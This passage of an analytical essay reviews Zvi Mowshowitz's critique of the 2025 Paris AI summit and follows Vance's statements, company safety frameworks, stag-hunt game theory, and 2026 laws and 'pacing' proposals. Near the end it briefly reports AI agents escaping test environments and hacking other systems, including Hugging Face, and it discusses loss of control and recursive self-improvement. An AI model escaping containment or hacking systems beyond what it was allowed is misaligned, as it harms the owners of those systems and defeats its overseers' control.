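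Mowshowitz also complains that Vance offered no way to keep the effect positive. Vance promised training, schools that teach pupils to supervise AI tools, and policies to make sure workers benefit, but gave no details. Brundage, who had helped build a team on the economic effects of AI, wrote that "there is no plan". Little had changed sixteen months later, when Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School said in The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) that he was not surprised, because no country seemed to have a worked-out plan for AI's effects on the labour force.

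Vance has since retreated from "never". In a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times, he conceded that technology causes "job disruptions" and said only that it "more often" helps workers than replaces them. City Journal, a conservative magazine, reported these remarks approvingly. On 1 December 2026, he warned that AI could "turn us into wage slaves in our own country", according to *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, from the news aggregator Semblen.

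### Racing, and the cost of failure

Mowshowitz would find the speech easier to respect if the government were doing everything else it could to win. Instead, he writes, it was taxing imported steel and aluminium, threatening tariffs on Canada, Mexico and even AI chips, banning wind and solar power on federal land, and restricting immigration. He also cites the sudden closure of PEPFAR, the American programme that pays for HIV treatment abroad, though the closure has little to do with AI beyond its effect on America's reputation.

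The administration's energy policy contradicts Vance's speech. Vance told the summit that AI could not take off without new power infrastructure, but three weeks earlier Donald Trump had halted federal approvals for wind projects. The word "banning" is too strong for solar, because the initial restriction on solar approvals was for sixty days. The evidence on trade is mixed, since Trump announced broad import tariffs in April 2025 but soon exempted computers and semiconductors. The $100,000 fee he imposed on new H-1B visas in September supports the complaint about immigration, because technology companies use these visas to hire skilled foreigners.

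Vance had a partial answer. His plan combined a "worker first approach to immigration" with training, and he wanted factories as well as software at home. A government can reasonably pursue several aims at once and accept slower progress in the AI race, but it is then harder for that government to argue that the delay from safety rules would be unacceptable.

All these objections rest on a premise that the post takes from Rob Miles, who makes videos explaining AI risk. Miles is enthusiastic about fusion, gene editing and space travel, and finds it depressing that governments have chosen to get out of the way of AI, the one technology where he thinks doing so is a terrible idea. "Most technologies fail in survivable ways," he writes, and he wants people to hold off on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until they understand what they are doing.

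Vance likened AI to the steam engine, and the comparison illustrates Miles's point. Early steam boilers often exploded, killing many passengers on American riverboats, and Congress passed safety laws in 1838 and 1852. Each explosion did limited damage and left most people alive to learn from it. A superintelligent system with the wrong aims might stop anyone from correcting it, leaving no second attempt. Even a fairly small chance of that could outweigh years of delayed benefits. The possibility also undermines the usual remedy of compensating victims and changing the rules after an accident. Mowshowitz says he trusts liability law where errors can be corrected, but that at some point with AI they no longer will be.

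He assumes this premise without arguing for it. To persuade a sceptic, he would have to show that companies may soon build such a system, that it could escape human control, and that lesser failures will not provide enough warning. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 described expert opinions on loss of control that ranged from implausible to likely. Mowshowitz expects "crises and disasters along the way", which lends some support to the view that society will learn in time, although he doubts that governments will respond wisely. His regular readers had met the arguments before, but a reader who agreed with Vance would find that the post treats the central disagreement as settled.

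Vance's supporters emphasise the harm that caution can do. R Street argues that Europe's many restrictive rules have discouraged investment, and that if governments hold back American companies too, China and other autocracies will fill the gap and spread censorship and surveillance. It favours "permissionless innovation", in which people may try new things without first proving them safe, and it welcomed the invitation to Europe as a chance to change course. Richards would rely mainly on existing laws. He worried more about American states than about Brussels, and asked Congress for a single national strategy to replace proposals in Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia. Sacks called the speech "brilliant", and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, endorsed it.

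For most uses of AI, these are good arguments. Courts can compensate people harmed by a faulty hiring tool or a bad medical chatbot, and regulators can then act on what went wrong. Neither R Street nor Richards considers a failure that nobody could fix, so they don't answer Miles's point, though Mowshowitz doesn't prove it.

### Vance since Paris

Mowshowitz described Vance as "very obviously a smart guy" who can change his mind when facts and the balance of power change, and hoped he would do so again. Vance soon seemed to. In the interview with Douthat, he said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI development runs out of control. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if that began to happen. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on. In *AI #117*, one of his weekly round-ups, Mowshowitz credited Vance with "remarkably good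 thoughts" and "actually thinking about it for real".

Vance's statements about AI in 2026 were mixed. *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he used that phrase in early September. When reporters asked him on 14 September about calls for a pause, he said the government was "concerned" but wanted to "regulate smartly" and stay ahead of China. He hoped that Congress and the White House would agree on any rules, so that they would last. He was more open to regulation here than he had been in Paris, and more open than Trump had been. Sunil quotes the president's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Yet *Vance says Americans should not be scared of AI* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Vance also said he didn't think Americans "should be scared of anything".

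That same month Vance warned of a "Frankenstein", a word CBN News used in the headline of *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans* (2026). *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Galbraith, 2026) dismisses his half-sceptical tone as an act and treats it as a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism. Vance has an electoral reason to sound worried, but that doesn't show the worry is false.

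Vance made his clearest statement at the end of September, after a White House meeting with technology executives. He complained of "a lot of doomerism" and dismissed the idea that AI would become Skynet, the system in the *Terminator* films that turns on humanity, according to Prokerala's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*. He also warned that frontier models already posed significant cybersecurity risks. This somewhat supports Brundage's interpretation, since Vance now accepts at least one serious danger from the models themselves. But he still talks about loss of control, the risk Mowshowitz most wanted him to reconsider, as though people had got the idea from films.

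Vance also still has his older concerns. At Samford, according to Semblen, he said that the people behind nearly every powerful model, with the possible exception of Musk, were "extremely secular" and "extremely progressive". The AI legislation he asked Congress for there was a law to protect free speech.

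## Voluntary commitments and the prospects for cooperation

The declaration did not address frontier risk and the US government was hostile to the subject, so Mowshowitz turned to the AI companies' written commitments. He predicted that the summits' "concrete legacy" would be the safety frameworks promised at Seoul. Several companies published theirs just in time for the Paris summit. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42, and a revised one from Google DeepMind.

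### The new frameworks

Mowshowitz thought Amazon handled security well in its framework but was confused about the largest dangers. Amazon treats the full automation of AI research as a critical capability mainly because it could speed up work on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz was far more afraid of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI that can replace human researchers could design its own successor, which could then design a better one. He excused Amazon partly because it was not training frontier models.

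Microsoft's framework pleasantly surprised Mowshowitz. The company promised to start testing once a model's training passed a set amount of computation or the model did well on general benchmarks. He especially liked its definition of dangerous autonomy, which covers a model that can do a range of tasks worth several days of human work and recover from complex errors. But he saw nothing to stop Microsoft's managers from evading the policy.

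xAI had published only a draft. He gave it credit for naming the exact benchmarks it would use and for admitting that its plans for loss of control were unfinished, but he suspected that the benchmarks were too easy. He also missed any mention of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

Mowshowitz dismissed Meta's framework because it "reeks with disdain for the whole process", and compared it to a child's forced apology. In the Paris post he was judging its tone, since he had reviewed the contents a week earlier. Wildeford applauded Meta's framework along with the other three. Meta had promised to stop development if a model reached a critical level of risk that the company could not reduce. A company's attitude may well predict how it will behave under pressure, but outsiders can still quote a grudging promise.

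Mowshowitz wrote that all major Western labs had now issued a framework. This is true only if Mistral was not a major lab, which was his opinion. Mistral had signed the commitments at Seoul but had not published a framework, and Wildeford was more worried that nobody seemed to care.

### Four conditions

Wildeford had argued that voluntary promises are a normal first stage of regulation. Airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations before the American government made them compulsory. Starting this way lets legislators see which rules work. Wildeford cited American environmental reviews, which can delay clean energy projects for years, as a warning about ineffective rules. Promises can also gain legal force indirectly. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often looks at what similar companies do, so a precaution that most AI developers take could become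 the standard even for developers that never promised to take it.

Mowshowitz agreed, on four conditions. The relevant companies must be few enough to hold responsible, and they must be willing to cooperate. Outsiders must be able to see what the companies are doing, and someone must be able and willing to intervene if a company breaks its word or the danger grows.

Mowshowitz found that only the first condition roughly held in February 2025. Meta failed the second. The third had depended on Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump had revoked, and on California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed. He had "less than no faith" in the new administration on the fourth.

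The fourth condition is demanding, because it means voluntary promises work only when the government could step in. Wildeford held a similar view and gave Google as an example of what happens without that prospect. In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It formally dropped that commitment in early 2025, and Wildeford observed that companies that drop such commitments face few immediate consequences.

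Both writers also feared that AI was moving too fast for promises to become law, and Microsoft's definition of autonomy shows how quickly AI can approach a threshold. In February 2026 METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can handle, estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of software tasks that take a person about 14.5 hours. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #157*, quoted METR's warning that the figure was extremely noisy, with a plausible range of 6 to 98 hours. Microsoft's definition requires more than software skills, but a year earlier Mowshowitz had treated it as describing a model too dangerous to release.

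### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

Wildeford described the competition between companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if everyone took care, but each gains by cutting corners. Mowshowitz corrected him, reminding readers "once again" that the situation is a stag hunt. He did not explain the difference, though it matters a good deal for what governments should do.

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other does too. The following illustrative numbers show the value of each outcome to one of two AI labs.

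| | Other lab shows restraint | Other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| **This lab shows restraint** | 4 | 0 |
| **This lab races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the other lab shows restraint. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is the better choice only if *p* is greater than two thirds. A lab will therefore hold back if it is fairly sure that its rival will too, but race if it has serious doubts, even though both labs prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome.

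If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, this becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing then yields 2 + 3*p* on average, which is always more than the 4*p* from not racing, so each lab races even if it is certain that the other will not.

The stag hunt explains why Mowshowitz thought the release of DeepSeek's models had done so much harm. He did not believe the Chinese company had caught up with the leading American labs, and he expected its shortage of good chips to hold it back. But people panicked, concluded that somebody was already defecting, and gave up on restraint. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that its rival will show restraint. Restraint is then worth 3 and racing 2.75. If the news lowers that estimate to 60 per cent, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so the lab starts to race, though only its opinion of its rival has changed. In a prisoner's dilemma the news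 would make no difference, because the lab would already be racing.

The opinion may also have been too pessimistic. A month before the summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described DeepSeek and other Chinese firms as converging with Western companies on safety promises.

The example also shows why the number of companies matters. If a lab has two rivals, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of showing restraint, the chance that both do is 64 per cent, which is already below two thirds.

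Companies in a prisoner's dilemma need a law with penalties, while those in a stag hunt need good reason to believe that their rivals are holding back. Inspections or published test results could provide much of that reason. This makes visibility, Mowshowitz's third condition, more important than he spelled out, and it fits his advice that governments start gathering information and building expertise immediately.

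Whether he was right about the game depends on what a company would gain by winning alone. Building superintelligence first looks enormously valuable to someone who thinks the danger is small, but offers little to someone who believes that a hasty one would probably kill everyone, including its makers. Both kinds of people run AI companies, so the labs may not all be playing the same game.

People who work on AI safety were still arguing about this in the summer of 2026. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who thought it was no longer rational for anyone at a frontier lab to work on making models more capable. Irving denied that the labs faced a prisoner's dilemma and argued that if one lab stopped, others would find it easier to follow. In the illustrative example, his view implies that mutual racing is now worse than being left behind.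 If mutual racing is worth −1 instead of 2, restraint is the better choice whatever the other lab does. Mowshowitz did not yet agree, but said he was much less confident than he had been two weeks earlier.

Policy analyst Samuel Hammond took the opposite view in the same discussion. He wrote that American companies felt trapped in a prisoner's dilemma with each other and, to a lesser extent, with China. He proposed an industry consortium under the Defense Production Act, with narrow antitrust exemptions, that could pay for outside testing and enforce coordinated delays.

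### "That dream seems to be dead"

Mowshowitz's first forecast is that the dream of the summits "seems to be dead". He later denies that all cooperation is dead. The two claims are compatible if the forecast applies only to the summit series, but he does not make that distinction himself. His second forecast is that the world could change course "potentially in quite a hurry", probably after crises and disasters.

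Readers on LessWrong disagreed about how much to conclude from one bad week. One commenter wanted safety plans to assume almost no help from the US government, and predicted that no regulation would seriously slow AI until it had made people obsolete in many jobs. Another thought the panic was excessive, because superintelligence might not arrive before 2030 and a lot can change in five years.

Connor Axiotes, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggested that the national AI safety institutes hold their own conferences, so that nobody would have to persuade each new host to care about safety. In his essay for RUSI, Ó hÉigeartaigh also argued for separate talks on security. Separate meetings would let specialists discuss threats in more detail than a crowd of a thousand can, but they would lose the heads of government and the publicity, which were much of what made Bletchley valuable.

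The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, confirmed the first forecast. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it would be an inspiring success if the leading companies were badly wrong about what was coming, but he did not think they were. More than 300,000 people took part, and poorer countries were better represented than at any such event he had seen. But while the heads of the companies had talked seriously to each other at Bletchley, he wrote that the organisers in Delhi "couldn't even get them to hold hands". There was also almost no Chinese participation, which he described as close to a tragedy.

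Dean Ball, who had worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, reported that many of the officials he met assumed frontier AI progress was levelling off. But at sessions more focused on safety, another participant, Elizabeth Cooper, heard anger from ambassadors that a handful of companies were deciding the future without them.

Mowshowitz agreed with Ball that the delegates were in denial, but wondered whether this might be for the best. Governments that understood AI's power but not its dangers would demand a share of it, and "more players only makes the game theory worse". He is right that cooperation in a stag hunt gets harder with more players. But it is an odd conclusion for someone who had lamented the loss of a forum where governments could learn about the dangers together.

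In the Paris post, Mowshowitz accused the Trump administration of hastening humanity's annihilation, but five months later, in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, he called its programme "a far better plan than I expected". The administration proposed to fund research on understanding and controlling AI systems, evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and tighten screening by laboratories that make genetic material. He had previously said that Vance opposed precautions of this kind.

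Mowshowitz praised the plan but criticised it for not mentioning AGI or loss of control, as did Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*. The administration wanted international governance to "promote innovation" and counter Chinese influence. Mowshowitz objected that international standards exist to keep countries out of a race to the bottom, so a government that wants to race at home should want something different abroad. He also admitted that people worried about AI had severely lowered their expectations of this administration. His change of mind therefore reflects lower expectations as well as a better policy.

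### New laws

In "The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit", Mowshowitz feared that the chance to regulate might already have passed, "especially on the Federal level". Seven months later, regulation came at the state level, when California's SB 53 turned the voluntary promise to publish a safety framework into a legal duty. Breaking a framework can now be unlawful, and employees who refuse to take part in a violation have some protection against retaliation.

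Even so, Mowshowitz called SB 53 and RAISE, a similar law in New York, helpful but "very watered down". Companies still write their own standards, and Ball pointed out that nobody checks whether they comply. Financial auditors do this for public companies, typically for less than 0.1 per cent of revenue, and Ball wanted something that would create comparable trust in AI. Mowshowitz added that the fines are too small to deter anyone. He said that OpenAI broke its commitments with GPT-5.3-Codex and that the main consequence was online debate. On his account, California had improved visibility but done little for the fourth condition.

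Europe has gone further. The EU kept its AI Act, although Mowshowitz had written that Europeans were heading for a "zero-safeguards plan" and cited the withdrawal of a proposed directive on AI liability. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

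The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers think the law doesn't cover such tests because of an exemption for research. If they are right, the EU can intervene once a model is on sale, but not necessarily while a company is still experimenting with it.

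After the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, which looked like another retreat, but the institute continued to fund research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. By February 2026 its Alignment Project had awarded its first 60 grants, worth £27 million in total.

### The calls to slow down

The second forecast, that attitudes might change quickly and after a crisis, began to come true in the summer of 2026. In late July, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to prepare ways to slow AI development if that became necessary. The public also learned that OpenAI's models had hacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Wildeford deserves some credit too, since he wrote after Paris that he expected the 2026 consensus to be "quite different".

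Senator Bernie Sanders then sent the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta a letter, reproduced by Mowshowitz, that quoted their companies' frameworks. All three companies had promised to stop or pause in some circumstances, which Sanders argued had arrived. He could not force them to act, but the frameworks gave him a promise to cite. OpenAI had by then invoked the "critical" threshold in its framework for a model called Astra. It locked the model down and took extra precautions, but did not want an extended pause, and Altman still meant to release Astra soon. The framework did affect OpenAI's conduct, but OpenAI decided how much.

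In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capability gains had to slow so that work on the risks could keep up. Karpf reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf agreed that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom, but asked why the industry should be trusted to police itself, especially when the proposal came from the company that was winning.

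At the end of November, Amodei (2026) answered part of that objection by proposing legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors, and slower frontier development overall. He rejected a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

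Michael Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) reports that Anthropic also acted alone, adopting a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one and delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. One would expect this gap in a stag hunt, where a company will accept much more restraint if its rivals must accept it too. The voluntary steps may not have cost Anthropic much, since Parekh notes that its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news.

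Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported Amodei's wish to let states pass stronger laws and keep companies liable for harm they cause. He was less impressed by Amodei's "race to the top", the theory that a responsible leading company pulls others towards better practices. He argued that such a company also pulls them towards superintelligence, and he considered even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

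Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, raised the problem the summits were meant to solve. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter, so an American law would probably not be enough. He would pause first, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

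The United States and China have made a small start on cooperation. Amodei praised the White House for agreeing to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, announced around a state visit in September 2026. He also cited a White House accord on superintelligence that supported placing evaluators inside companies. Each country can learn something through the hotline about what is going wrong on the other side, though the hotline doesn't oblige either to hold back. In February 2025, Mowshowitz complained that officials would not even ask to be told about the largest training runs, for fear of losing to China.

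France also returned to the subject on 9 November 2026, when it joined five other countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.
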